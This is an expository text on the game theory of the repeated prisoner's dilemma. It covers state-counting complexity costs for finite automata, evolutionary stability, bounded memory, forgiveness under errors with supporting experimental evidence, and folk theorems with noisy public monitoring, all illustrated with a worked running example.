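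Permanent defection passes the stricter test, and so does taking turns. Players can take turns using a machine with one cooperating state and one defecting state. The machine always defects the round after it cooperates, and it returns to cooperating only after the other player cooperates. If the two players start in opposite states, they alternate between CD and DC and average 67.5 points each. If a player defects when it is their turn to cooperate, the other keeps defecting in the next round. The defecting state is used both to collect the 120 points and to punish, so neither player can drop it. Rubinstein compares the loss of unused states to the way institutions and human abilities decay when people do not use them regularly.

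### How high the cost can go

Tie-breaking costs show which outcomes are fragile, but not how large a cost each can withstand. Muhammad and Joseph subtract an actual cost λ per state from each player's long-run average payoff. Their "password machine" defects N times before it cooperates. The table shows this machine for N = 2.

| State | Move | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
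|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | D | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | D | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | C | 3 | 1 |

Two copies of this machine defect twice and then cooperate forever. Each player earns 75 − 3λ, since the opening rounds do not affect a long-run average. A player with fewer than three states cannot defect twice and then start cooperating, because the opponent's moves are the same in both opening rounds and the player needs separate states to tell those rounds apart. The best alternative with fewer states is to always defect. The opponent then cycles through its three states, and the defector earns 30, 30 and 120 in turn, for an average of 60 before the cost of its one state. The password machine's two extra states are worthwhile if 75 − 3λ is at least 60 − λ, which means λ is at most 7.5.

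For a password of any length, the highest cost at which neither player wants to switch is

g(N) = [N(R − P) − (T − R)] / [N(N + 1)].

| Opening defections, N | States | Average payoff from always defecting | Highest cost per state, g(N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 75 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 60 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 52.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 48 | 6.75 |
| 5 | 6 | 45 | 6 |

A longer password makes defection less profitable but requires more states. With N = 1, a permanent defector alternates between 30 and 120 and averages 75, the same as a cooperator, so even the smallest cost per state makes defection the better choice. Rubinstein's example of a cooperative equilibrium has only one opening defection, but its payoffs give a smaller temptation to defect.

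Muhammad and Joseph prove that no other pair of machines can sustain mutual cooperation at a higher cost than the best password machine can. Every state must appear in play, or the player would drop it. The repeating part is CC forever, which takes one state, so the players must go through all the other states in the opening. Against a permanent defector, a machine built this way has to cooperate at least once every n rounds, where n is its number of states. This gives the defector a minimum payoff, which leads to the same formula.

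Any positive cost per state removes some of the equilibrium payoffs available when states are free. No player will use more than 1 + (T − P)/λ states, which is 91 when λ is 1, because a larger machine would cost more than it could gain over permanent defection. There are finitely many machines up to that size, so there are finitely many equilibrium payoffs, whereas free states allow infinitely many. The loss may be small in practice, since the remaining payoffs can be close to those removed.

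In the running game, players can sustain taking turns at exploiting each other at a higher cost per state, λ, than they can sustain mutual cooperation. A player who alternates earns 67.5 − 2λ. Defecting always would earn 30 − λ, which is better only if λ exceeds 37.5. Cooperating always, and letting the other player exploit every second round, would earn an average of 45 − λ because it needs only one state. This is better once λ exceeds 22.5, so alternation breaks down above that cost. If the cost per state is 10, players can sustain alternation but not mutual cooperation, even though mutual cooperation pays more.

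| What the players can sustain | Highest cost per state in the running game | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Every payoff available with free states | 0 | Proved |
| Mutual cooperation, with machines fixed at the start | 7.5 | Proved |
| Mutual cooperation, with machines open to change during play | None above 0 | Proved |
| Anything except mutual defection, with machines open to change | Between 22.5 and 37.5 | Range proved, 22.5 conjectured |
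| Anything except mutual defection, with machines fixed at the start | Between 22.5 and 45 | Range proved, 22.5 conjectured |

The evidence for the two conjectures is a computer search over five sets of payoffs. It covered every pair of machines with up to two states and a sample of those with three. That is a small part of the possibilities, given that a password machine already needs three states to work in the running game.

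### How much depends on the way of counting

Rubinstein called the number of states a "fairly naive" measure of complexity, and the results depend on which measure is used. Muhammad and Joseph mention a 1990 paper by Banks and Sundaram that also counts the transitions between states, so a strategy is penalized for monitoring the other player as well as for remembering. Under that measure, the only equilibrium outcome in the repeated dilemma is mutual defection in every round.

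Hernández and Solan instead let players choose their machines at random, so that each knows only the probabilities of the machines the other might use. With this change, the players can again get arbitrarily close to any feasible payoffs above minmax as the cost per state approaches zero.

In Hernández and Solan's construction, the players first punish each other and then play a long, fixed sequence of moves, called babbling. In the cycle that follows, each machine reuses some of the states from the babbling phase. A reused state has to accept two different moves by the opponent, so an opponent who knew which states were reused could exploit them. Because the players choose their machines at random, the opponent would have to guess, and a wrong guess leads to punishment. An opponent with a large machine could identify the reused states by experiment, but a positive cost per state makes that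 unprofitable and so helps the players cooperate.

### Costs in an evolving population

Another approach is to study which machines can persist in a population where successful ones become more common. A machine is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, it can drive out any rare alternative, or mutant.

Binmore and Samuelson (1991), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, modified this definition and found that only outcomes with the highest combined payoff are stable. In the dilemma, that means mutual cooperation after an opening phase. Under their definition, the size of a machine matters only when two machines earn equal payoffs in a mixed population. Permanent defection is not stable because a few tit-for-tat players can earn more than the defectors. In the long run they average 30 against defectors, the same as the defectors themselves,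 and 75 against each other. Their second state does not count against them because their payoff is already higher.

Volij (2001), in *In defense of DEFECT*, objects to this order of comparison. Under the standard definition, a mutant's extra state lowers its score in every match, including the many matches against defectors in which the state gains nothing, so a rare mutant loses. If an extra state lowers the score by 1 point in the running game, tit-for-tat players do better than permanent defectors only when they make up more than 1/45 (about 2.2%) of the population. Volij also shows that a machine can pass Binmore and Samuelson's test without being a Nash equilibrium, since a player who meets only copies of it might prefer a smaller machine.

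Under the standard definition of evolutionary stability, with ties broken by size, Volij proves that permanent defection is the only evolutionarily stable machine. The proof begins by changing the password machine so that it defects N times and then cooperates whatever the other player does. This mutant has as many states as the original and earns the same payoffs against both versions, so nothing prevents it from spreading. Once it has spread, permanent defectors can exploit it.

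Cooper (1996), in *Supergames Played by Finite Automata with Finite Costs of Complexity*, obtained a folk theorem instead. Cooper used small positive costs and neutral stability, which requires only that no mutant can do better than the existing machine, so the harmless mutant no longer makes that machine unstable. If the cost is small enough, both players can receive approximately any equal payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Cooper attributed the difference from Binmore and Samuelson's result to the positive costs. Volij attributed it to the definition of stability, which is more convincing because neutral stability gives a folk theorem even when size only breaks ties.

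van Veelen and García (2012), in *In and out of Equilibrium II*, extended Cooper's analysis to players who discount the future. Their cooperative machines also have to begin by defecting, and with discounting the opening lowers the payoff. In the running game, a machine that opens with two defections and repeats them after any later defection needs a δ above 0.618, just like two rounds of punishment.

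They also ran simulations, in which cooperation became more common as the cost per state fell, and approached the level they found without any cost. Permanent defection is the most stable machine in theory, but a population can leave it in two steps. First, a slightly larger machine that starts by defecting and then copies its opponent can spread by chance if the cost per state is low, because it behaves exactly like a permanent defector while everyone defects. Machines that start by cooperating then do well against it. This route is harder in a large population, where chance plays a smaller part and even a slight cost disadvantage matters more. The published version, *In and out of equilibrium II* (2019), concludes that average cooperation can lie anywhere between zero and its level without costs, depending on the size of the cost and of the population.

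### Too few states to count to the last round

Limiting the number of states in each player's machine can make cooperation possible in a game with a known last round, where backward induction would otherwise rule it out. Here, as in the models without complexity costs, extra states within the limit do not reduce a player's payoff.

Suppose the running game lasts exactly 100 rounds, both players use grim trigger, and neither can have more than 98 states. Cooperating 99 times and defecting in the last round takes 100 states, because the other player's constant cooperation doesn't indicate the round number. With 98 states, a player must defect by round 98 or not at all. A player who defects in round 98 gains 45 points in that round but loses 45 in each of the last two. Neither player can gain by defecting, so both cooperate to the end.

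Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* presents a theorem, first published in 1985, that covers much larger machines. For any whole number k, if the game is long enough and the limit on each player's states lies between the kth root and the kth power of the number of rounds, some equilibrium gives both players within 1/k of the payoff from mutual cooperation. For k = 3 and 1,000 rounds, the range would run from 10 states to a billion, although the theorem does not guarantee that 1,000 rounds are enough.

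Machines with a billion states could easily count to 1,000, so the players have to use those states for something else. They begin by exchanging randomly chosen messages, coded as short strings of C and D, and each must repeat the other's message correctly. If either makes a mistake, both defect from then on. A player needs nearly all its states to be ready for every possible message. Counting to the last round after one message would use up the states needed to answer many others. The player would gain a few points if that message came up, but lose the whole benefit of cooperation if it received a message it could no longer answer.

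This no longer works if the machines are large enough for both jobs. Neyman shows that when the limit grows exponentially with the number of rounds, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as without a limit, so players in the dilemma always defect. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* proves a general version for two players. As the game gets longer, the equilibrium payoffs approach the full set of feasible payoffs above minmax if both limits are at least equal to the number of rounds and one of them grows more slowly than exponentially.

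The theorem shows that backward induction depends on players being able to carry out very complicated plans. It is less persuasive as an account of why real people cooperate. Counting to ten takes only ten states, and people in a long game are unlikely to exchange coded messages to stop each other from counting.

### Punishing a player with a shorter memory

Unequal limits matter most in games where the best punishment is unpredictable. In a game of matching heads and tails, a player with n states can choose a random sequence of n moves and repeat it. An opponent could learn the sequence and win every time, but only with an enormously larger machine. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that as both machines grow, the value of the game approaches that of a single round even if one player's number of states is a fixed power of the other's, such as its square.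 Neyman shows that an exponential advantage is enough. In heads and tails, the larger machine needs more than about 2ⁿ states, which is over a million when n is 20. Lehrer proved a similar result in 1988 for players who remember a limited number of rounds.

A much smaller difference can matter when two players coordinate against a third. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, by Bavly and Peretz, gives an example in which each player chooses one of two sides, and player 3 loses a point whenever all three choose the same side. If players 1 and 2 toss separate coins, all three match a quarter of the time. If players 1 and 2 always choose the same side and player 3 cannot predict which, all three match half the time.

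With unlimited memory, player 3 sees everything that players 1 and 2 could use to coordinate their punishment, so they cannot raise player 3's average loss above a quarter of a point. If players 1 and 2 remember k rounds, they can follow a shared pattern that looks random and repeats only after 2k rounds. If player 3 remembers fewer than 2k rounds, player 3 has forgotten the start of the pattern by the time it repeats and cannot predict the next move from past ones. This can work even if player 3 remembers somewhat more than players 1 and 2 do.

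Player 3 can fight back by choosing sides in an order that records earlier events, which keeps that record within the remembered rounds. But these moves may lose player 3 points, and the punishers can read the record too. Peretz showed in 2013 that for any fixed ratio of player 3's memory to the punishers', such as a hundred to one, there is a game in which the punishers can still coordinate almost perfectly.

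Bavly and Peretz prove that the protection becomes complete in the limit if the ratio of the victim's memory to the punishers' grows without bound. In its simplest form, their bound limits the extra loss to a constant times the square root of k/m, where the punishers remember k rounds and the victim remembers m. In the three-player example, with long memories, the bound guarantees some protection once player 3 remembers about 133 times as many rounds as the punishers. At 10,000 times as many, the extra loss is at most about 0.03 points a round.

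## Allowing for mistakes in play

If a punishment deters everyone, the players never have to carry it out, so its severity doesn't reduce their payoffs. This changes once players make mistakes. A clerk may quote the wrong price, or a patrol may cross a border in fog, and the other side sees a defection. The usual model gives each player a small probability e, in every round, of making the opposite of the intended move. Both players see the actual moves, but neither sees what the other intended.

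The victim cannot excuse accidents, because a deliberate defector could claim to have had one. Any rule that deters deliberate defection must therefore punish accidental defection too, so even players who would never cheat each other sometimes punish each other.

### One mistake, round by round

Suppose both players of the running game intend to cooperate in round 1, but player 1 defects by accident. The table shows what follows if nobody makes another mistake. The last column compares the players' combined payoff with the 150 points a round from mutual cooperation.

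| Rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | DC | DD | DD | DD | 15, then 90 in every later round |
| Mutual defection for two rounds | DC | DD | DD | CC | 195 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | DC | DD | CC | CC | 105 |
| Tit-for-tat | DC | CD | DC | CD | 15 in every round |
| Penance for two rounds | DC | CD | CD | CC | 45 |
| Penance for one round | DC | CD | CC | CC | 30 |

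The pair loses 90 points in a round of mutual defection but only 15 in a round of lone defection, which mostly transfers points from one player to the other. Penance loses few points because it consists entirely of lone defections. Even tit-for-tat's endless alternation has a present-value loss of only 75 points for the pair at a δ of 0.8, compared with 87 for win-stay lose-shift and 375 for grim trigger.

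The rules also divide the loss from player 1's mistake differently. With one round of penance, player 1 gains 45 points and then loses 60, while player 2 loses 60 and then gains 45, so each ends up 15 points worse off. With win-stay lose-shift, player 1 gains 45 and then loses 45, so player 2 bears the whole loss of 105 points.

### When mistakes keep happening

Over a long game, tit-for-tat does much worse, because a second mistake can turn the alternation into mutual defection. Two tit-for-tat players are always in one of three patterns: mutual cooperation, alternation or mutual defection. A mistake by either player turns mutual cooperation into alternation. During the alternation, a mistake by the player who should cooperate leads to mutual defection, and a mistake by the player who should defect restores cooperation. Mutual defection lasts until a mistake by either player starts the alternation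 again.

The players therefore leave mutual cooperation and mutual defection equally often, and spend a quarter of their time in each and half in the alternation. CC, CD, DC and DD each occur in a quarter of the rounds, so the long-run average is (75 + 15 + 120 + 30)/4 = 60 points. Making mistakes rarer makes each pattern last longer but does not raise this average.

Grim trigger with a memory of one round does even worse. One mistake ends cooperation, which resumes only if both players cooperate by mistake in the same round. With an error rate of 1%, the players intend to cooperate in 0.5% of rounds and average about 31 points.

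These averages describe very long games. With a δ of 0.9, the discounted average is about 68 points under grim trigger and 73 under tit-for-tat. If δ is the chance of continuing, players with that δ can expect ten rounds, and many short games end without a mistake.

*Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* lists the 16 strategies that respond to the last round without randomising. Only three of them recover from mistakes well enough to cooperate with themselves almost all the time as errors become rare: unconditional cooperation, win-stay lose-shift, and a rule that defects only after mutual defection. Of these, only win-stay lose-shift can be an equilibrium, and in the running game its single round of punishment is too short to deter defection. Errors weaken the punishment further, because a deliberate defection goes unpunished if the other player defects by accident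 in the same round, and a player who cooperates may still face the punishment because of the other's mistake.

Mistakes also change which strategies are equilibria. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) point out in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* that every history can occur once mistakes are possible, so even a Nash equilibrium must give each player a best choice after every history. In the running game, tit-for-tat was already not subgame perfect, and with mistakes it is not a Nash equilibrium either, because a player patient enough to cooperate would rather forgive than retaliate. Fudenberg and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the payoffs in their experiment.

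### Generous tit-for-tat

One remedy is to retaliate only some of the time. A player using generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after the other player defects. When a mistake starts the alternation, the player whose turn it is to retaliate forgives with probability q, and forgiveness returns both players to cooperation. The alternation lasts (1 − q)/q further rounds on average, which is three when q is 0.25. With an error rate of 1%, setting q to 0.25 raises the long-run average from 60 to about 74.4.

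Too much forgiveness would encourage deliberate defection. To find how much forgiveness is safe, suppose player 2 uses generous tit-for-tat, nobody makes mistakes and the players care only about their long-run average payoff. Player 2 reacts only to player 1's last move, so player 1 needs to consider just three plans.

- Always cooperating earns R = 75.
- Always defecting earns qT + (1 − q)P = 30 + 90q. This is no more than 75 if q is at most (R − P)/(T − P) = 0.5.
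- Alternating between defection and cooperation earns T = 120 in one round and qR + (1 − q)S = 15 + 60q in the next. The average is no more than 75 if q is at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) = 0.25.

The largest safe rate of forgiveness is the smaller of the two limits:

q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = 0.25.

Occasional defection is the harder plan to deter. Each defection gains 45 points immediately, and retaliation in the next round takes away 60, so player 2 must retaliate at least three times out of four.

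Players who discount the future must be less forgiving, because retaliation comes a round later. The limit on forgiveness becomes 1 − 0.75/δ, which is about 0.17 when δ is 0.9, 0.06 when it is 0.8, and zero when it is 0.75.

### Partner strategies

Generous tit-for-tat is a partner strategy. Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, define this as a strategy that is never the first to defect and that forms a Nash equilibrium when both players use it. An opponent of a player who uses such a strategy therefore cannot do better than to cooperate in every round. The definition uses long-run average payoffs without discounting, and it requires only a Nash equilibrium, not a subgame-perfect one. In the running game, for example, two generous tit-for-tat players who have both just defected would each do better by cooperating at once than by following the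 strategy.

Ordinary tit-for-tat is also a partner strategy. A tit-for-tat player defects as often as the opponent in the long run, so both get the same average. Their averages cannot add up to more than 150, so the opponent cannot get more than 75. But the definition of a partner strategy assumes error-free play, and tit-for-tat averages only 60 when players make mistakes.

A partner strategy also doesn't guarantee its user a good result against every opponent. Against a permanent defector, a generous player with a q of 0.25 averages 26.25, less than the minmax payoff, while the defector gets 52.5. Defecting hurts the defector, who would have earned 75 by cooperating, but it hurts the generous player more. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* reports a supercomputer search for partner strategies whose users also never earn less than their opponents. A tiny fraction of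 the strategies with three rounds of memory and no randomising meet both requirements.

Glynatsi and colleagues looked for partner strategies among those that respond to the opponent's last n moves. They could not check every possible reply, but they proved that the opponent always has a best reply that involves no chance and depends only on its own last n moves. That leaves 16 replies to test when n is 2 and 256 when n is 3.

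The conditions for a partner strategy are simplest in the donation game, where cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. Suppose a player counts the opponent's defections in the last n rounds and cooperates with a probability that depends on this count. For this to be a partner strategy, the highest permitted probability falls by c/(nb) with each remembered defection. With four rounds of memory and a benefit of twice the cost, the limit is 87.5% after one defection, 75% after two, and 50% after four.

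In the running game, a player with one round of memory can cooperate with a probability of 0.25 after the opponent defects. A player who counts defections over two rounds can cooperate with a probability of 0.625 when one of the opponent's last two moves was a defection, and 0.4375 when both were. The total expected penalty for a lone defection is still 45 points, because the defection now lowers the chance of cooperation in two rounds, with an expected loss of 22.5 points in each. Each defection also still provokes an average of 0.75 defections in return, so the longer memory does little to shorten the disputes that follow mistakes.

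Some popular forgiving rules are too lenient to be partner strategies. Under tit-for-two-tats, a player retaliates only after two defections in a row. In the running game, an opponent who defects every second round never faces retaliation and averages 97.5 points.

Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, return to one round of memory but allow any finite number of actions. Their result covers additive games, in which a player's payoff is the sum of two amounts, one determined by the player's own action and the other by the opponent's. The donation game is additive, but the running game is not, because defecting gains 45 points against a cooperator and only 15 against a defector.

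In an additive game, it is enough to compare opponents who repeat one action forever. Each equilibrium strategy can be classified by the set of actions that two players using it play against each other. An opponent who keeps to those actions, in any order and proportion, gets the best available payoff. Partner strategies are the equilibria in which this set contains only cooperation. "Equalizer" strategies, at the other extreme, use every action and give every opponent the same payoff.

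Suppose full cooperation costs 1 and gives the other player 3, while moderate cooperation costs 0.5 and gives 2. A player who always cooperates fully against a partner strategy gets 3 − 1 = 2. An opponent who always cooperates moderately saves 0.5, so the partner can return an average benefit of at most 2.5. After defection, which saves the full cost of 1, the limit is 2. This analysis, like the 2024 one, uses Nash equilibrium and undiscounted averages, so its limits on forgiveness are too loose for players who care more about the near future.

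### An experiment with random errors

Fudenberg and colleagues tested how people deal with mistakes by having a computer reverse some of their moves. The 384 participants, at a Harvard laboratory, played a series of repeated donation games with different partners. After each round, the game continued with a probability of 7/8. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with a probability of 1/8. Participants learned when it had changed their own move, but not when it had changed their partner's. Cooperating cost 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment.

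The table shows how often participants cooperated in their last four games.

| Benefit divided by cost | Error rate | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 54% | 32% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 75% | 49% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 79% | 61% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 76% | 59% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 87% | 82% |
| 4 | 0 | 83% | 78% |

Errors made people slower to retaliate. When the benefit of cooperation was four times its cost, participants kept cooperating after their partner's first defection 42% of the time with no errors, 77% at an error rate of 1/16 and 66% at 1/8. Errors also made them more willing to resume cooperation after punishing someone, which they did 19%, 47% and 32% of the time at the same three error rates. In a questionnaire, many said they had attributed the first defection to chance.

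Fudenberg and colleagues identified strategies by estimating which mixture of 20 candidates best fitted the participants' choices. When errors were common and the benefit was at least twice the cost, they classified 60% to 63% of participants as using lenient strategies, which tolerate at least one defection. These included tit-for-two-tats and a form of grim trigger that starts only after three consecutive rounds with a defection. They found no evidence that anyone used win-stay lose-shift, even in the treatments where it is an equilibrium.

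Leniency was profitable when the benefit of cooperation was four times the cost and the error rate was 1/8. A player using tit-for-two-tats could expect 29.7 units a game against the other participants, compared with 21.0 for a permanent defector. Yet an estimated 23% of participants used permanent defection. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that people who almost never tried cooperating had no chance to learn that it earned more. When the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost, permanent defection did best.

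Tit-for-two-tats is not an equilibrium in any of the treatments, because a player could exploit its leniency. But doing so would have earned only 0.2% more than the best cooperative strategy in the treatment with the largest benefit, and nobody seems to have discovered this. Errors can even make a grim trigger that tolerates one bad round an equilibrium. A player could otherwise defect once without being punished, but when errors are possible, a player who does so risks permanent punishment if a mistake follows. In the treatment with the largest benefit, this risk is enough to deter defection at error rates between about 3% and 28%.

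For the experiment in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, FORRT's atlas of replication studies lists one replication, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and records it as successful.

### The payback strategy

The estimates depend on which candidate strategies are included. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data after adding a strategy they call payback. It is one-round penance with the rule that if both players defect while neither owes anything, they ignore the defections and continue to cooperate.

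With an error rate of 1/8 and a benefit of four times the cost, two payback players can expect 38.8 units each over a game, compared with 30.6 for two tit-for-tat players and 19.6 for two grim-trigger players. Error-free cooperation would give 48. Payback is also an equilibrium in all six treatments. This contradicts the original article, which gives permanent defection as the only equilibrium when the benefit is 1.5 times the cost. Bigoni and colleagues calculate that payback needs a δ of at least 0.85 in that case, just below the experiment's 0.875.

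In the new estimates, payback accounts for 7% to 17% of participants, and the share of tit-for-tat falls to zero in four of the six treatments. The two strategies are hard to tell apart in games that last about eight rounds. When Bigoni and colleagues used a short list of four candidates and replaced tit-for-tat with payback, the fit became slightly worse in three treatments and stayed the same or improved in the other three. Payback is therefore a plausible alternative to tit-for-tat, but the data don't show that participants had it in mind. Lenient strategies keep most of their share in either analysis.

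Payback also helps explain where cooperation rose most. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to use tit-for-tat or to defect forever should cooperate only if the benefit is at least 2.5 times the cost. If payback replaces tit-for-tat, a benefit of twice the cost is enough, and the largest increase in cooperation occurred between benefit-to-cost ratios of 1.5 and 2. Bigoni and colleagues found this match after seeing the results, so it needs a test on new data.

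### How much to forgive

Generous tit-for-tat requires choosing one number, the forgiveness rate q. In the running game, each isolated mistake lowers the pair's combined score by an average of 15/q points, and deterring deliberate defection requires a δ of at least 0.75/(1 − q).

| Forgiveness rate, q | Combined loss from one mistake | Lowest δ that deters defection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 300 | 0.79 |
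| 0.10 | 150 | 0.83 |
| 0.20 | 75 | 0.94 |
| 0.25 | 60 | None below 1 |

A small amount of forgiveness greatly reduces the damage from mistakes. Raising q from 0.05 to 0.10 halves the damage and requires only slightly more patience. Raising it from 0.20 to 0.25 saves 15 points but removes the deterrent for anyone who discounts the future at all.

Players who punish with mutual defection face a similar choice about how long to continue. The next table compares the rules at an error rate of 1%. Even two players who always tried to cooperate would average only 74.8 points at this rate.

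| Rule | Long-run average | Lowest δ without errors | Lowest δ with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 31 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Mutual defection for two rounds | 73.2 | 0.618 | 0.64 |
| Tit-for-tat | 60 | 0.75 (Nash only) | None |
| Penance for one round | 74.7 | 0.75 | 0.754 |
| Penance for two rounds | 74.6 | 0.5 | 0.51 |

Two rounds of penance deter defection at almost the same δ as grim trigger, but mistakes lower payoffs by only a fraction of a point a round, because most of what the offender loses goes to the victim. At an error rate of 10%, the lowest δ that deters defection is about 0.61 for two-round penance and 0.63 for grim trigger, since frequent mistakes leave grim-trigger players with little future cooperation to protect. One-round penance needs a δ of about 0.81. A pair with a δ of 0.78 could therefore rely on one round when mistakes are rare, but would have to add a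 second if mistakes became common.

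## Allowing for imperfect observation of past play

A mistaken move does less harm to cooperation if both players see it, but often players cannot see each other's moves. A firm whose sales fall may not know whether its rival secretly cut prices or customers simply bought less. Under public monitoring, all players see the same noisy signal, such as a published market price. Under private monitoring, each player sees a separate noisy signal, such as the firm's own sales, and does not know what the others saw. Private monitoring is harder to deal with because the players may disagree about whether a punishment has begun.

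### One signal for both players

Suppose both players see a signal, either good or bad, after each round of the running game. The signal is good with probability 0.9 if both cooperated, 0.4 if only one defected and 0.1 if both defected. A player's payoff must not reveal the other player's move, so 120, 75, 30 and 15 are now average payoffs. For example, a cooperator might gain 87 points after a good signal and lose 33 after a bad one, while a defector gets 300 after a good signal and nothing after a bad one.

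The signal does not show who defected, so the players can only punish both of them together. Defecting gains 45 points and raises the chance of a bad signal by 0.5. To deter defection, a bad signal must therefore cost each player 90 points in future payoffs. Bad signals also come in 10% of the rounds in which both cooperate, at an average cost of 9 points a round. The best symmetric payoff is

R − (1 − 0.9)(T − R)/(0.9 − 0.4) = 75 − 9 = 66.

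The players can reach a payoff of 66 by using a public random draw after each bad signal to decide whether to switch to permanent defection. At a δ of 0.9, switching lowers each player's present value by 324 points, so they should switch after about 28% of bad signals. If δ is below about 0.714, switching lowers it by less than 90 points, and even switching after every bad signal is not enough to deter defection.

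Without a public draw, the players can adjust the length of the punishment instead. At a δ of 0.9, four rounds of mutual defection after a bad signal are enough to deter defection, though three are slightly too few. With four rounds, each player averages 64.4. Economists have used the same reasoning to explain occasional price wars in cartels where nobody has cheated.

More patience does not raise the payoff above 66. At a δ of 0.99, the players need to switch after only 2.5% of bad signals, but each switch leads to a loss of 3,564 points. The expected loss from a bad signal is still 90, because it has to offset a temptation to defect that does not depend on δ.

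A more accurate signal would reduce the loss from 9 points a round to 0.9 if bad signals came after 1% of cooperative rounds and 51% of lone defections. But if a bad signal is no more than twice as likely after a lone defection as after mutual cooperation, the loss is at least 45 points a round, so cooperation is worth no more than permanent defection.

### Punishing one player and rewarding the other

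Now suppose that a bad signal also implicates one of the players, though not always the right one.

| Moves | Good | Implicates player 1 | Implicates player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| DC | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| CD | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| DD | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The implicated player can now do penance by cooperating while the other defects. Compared with normal play, the implicated player loses about 59 points a round and the other gains about 46, so the pair loses only 13. Penance has to last the equivalent of about 1.9 rounds to deter defection. The players use public draws to decide when to stop, but they always continue if the signal implicates the same player again, which gives that player a reason to cooperate. At a δ of 0.9, this plan is an equilibrium and gives each player an average of about 73.8 points.

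Patient players can recover most of the remaining loss by keeping a running balance of the signals that implicate each player. A signal that implicates player 1 cancels an earlier one that implicated player 2, and penance begins only when the balance is large. Being implicated still hurts a defector, because it moves the balance towards penance. But when both players are honest, signals are equally likely to move the balance in either direction, so the players rarely have to do penance.

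Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved that under certain conditions, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above minmax, even though they see only a noisy public signal. The main condition is that, from some combinations of actions, no deviation by one player produces the same signal probabilities as a deviation by another. At mutual cooperation, the three-valued signal meets this condition but the two-valued signal does not, because a good signal has a probability of 0.4 whichever player defects.

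The condition allows the players to choose future payoffs along a straight line, so that one gains at a fixed rate as the other loses. Songzi Du pointed out a mistake in the proof of this step, and a later *Erratum* gives a correct proof of the original claim.

A blog summary, *fudenberg levine and maskin* (2010), distinguishes several versions of the theorem. Two of them rely on Friedman's threat of returning to a one-shot equilibrium, but this does not restrict the result in the dilemma.

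Even with the two-valued signal, patient players can do slightly better than 66 by taking turns exploiting each other. When player 1 is supposed to cooperate alone, a good signal becomes less likely if player 1 deviates by defecting and more likely if player 2 deviates by cooperating. Player 1 would gain 15 points by defecting but lower the chance of a good signal from 0.4 to 0.1, so a good signal must be worth 50 points more to player 1 than a bad one. Those 50 points can come from player 2's future payoffs, so the pair loses nothing and their averages can approach 67.5 each.

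### When a finite memory is not enough

Under perfect monitoring, patient players with a long enough finite memory can sustain almost everything that players with unlimited memory can. Cole and Kocherlakota showed in 2005 that this can fail when players see only a noisy public signal. They considered strongly symmetric equilibria, in which both players behave the same way after every sequence of signals. Mailath and Olszewski explain that, for some parameters, finite memory allows only one payoff in these equilibria, while unlimited memory allows more.

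The running game with the two-valued signal is such a case. If the players remember only the last M signals, two records that differ only in the oldest signal lead to the same future, because that signal drops out before the next round. A good signal in the current round is therefore worth the same number of future points, d, after either record.

Mutual cooperation requires d to be at least 45/0.5 = 90. For mutual defection, neither player can gain by cooperating alone. A player who does so loses 15 points and raises the chance of a good signal from 0.1 to 0.4, so d must be at most 15/0.3 = 50. Because d cannot meet both conditions, the players cannot cooperate after one record and defect after the other. If d is between 50 and 90, the only symmetric equilibrium of the round is for both to randomise, with the same probabilities after either record.

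The oldest signal therefore has no effect on play, and a memory of M signals is no better than one of M − 1. The same argument applies to each remaining signal in turn, until the players have no memory and always defect. This holds for every M and every δ, so players with finite memory get 30 points a round, whereas players with unlimited memory can get 66.

The result depends on how often a good signal follows mutual defection. If that probability is 0.3 instead of 0.1, mutual defection requires only that d be at most 150, so both conditions can be met. The players can then cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one. This rule requires them to remember one signal and is an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.91. When δ is 0.95, it gives each player about 65.1 points on average if they begin by cooperating.

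The argument also assumes that players look only at the shared signals. A player who remembers defecting in the last round knows that a punishment is under way, even if the signal that started it has dropped out of the window.

Hörner and Olszewski (2006), in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?*, obtained a positive result for equilibria that use only public signals. They divided the game into long regular phases and short communication phases. In a regular phase, players behave much as they do in the theorem with unlimited memory. In the communication phase that follows, they use their moves to announce the payoffs they should receive in the next phase, and can then forget how they reached those payoffs.

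Messages sent this way are noisy, so the players repeat them. Sending a message also affects the sender's current payoff, so a public draw sometimes selects a continuation that compensates for the difference. Players have a reason to lie, because nobody wants to announce a low payoff for themselves. With two players, each must be able to force the other's future payoff down to its lowest level. Hörner and Olszewski therefore cover only payoffs above a one-shot equilibrium in two-player games, which again is no restriction in the dilemma.

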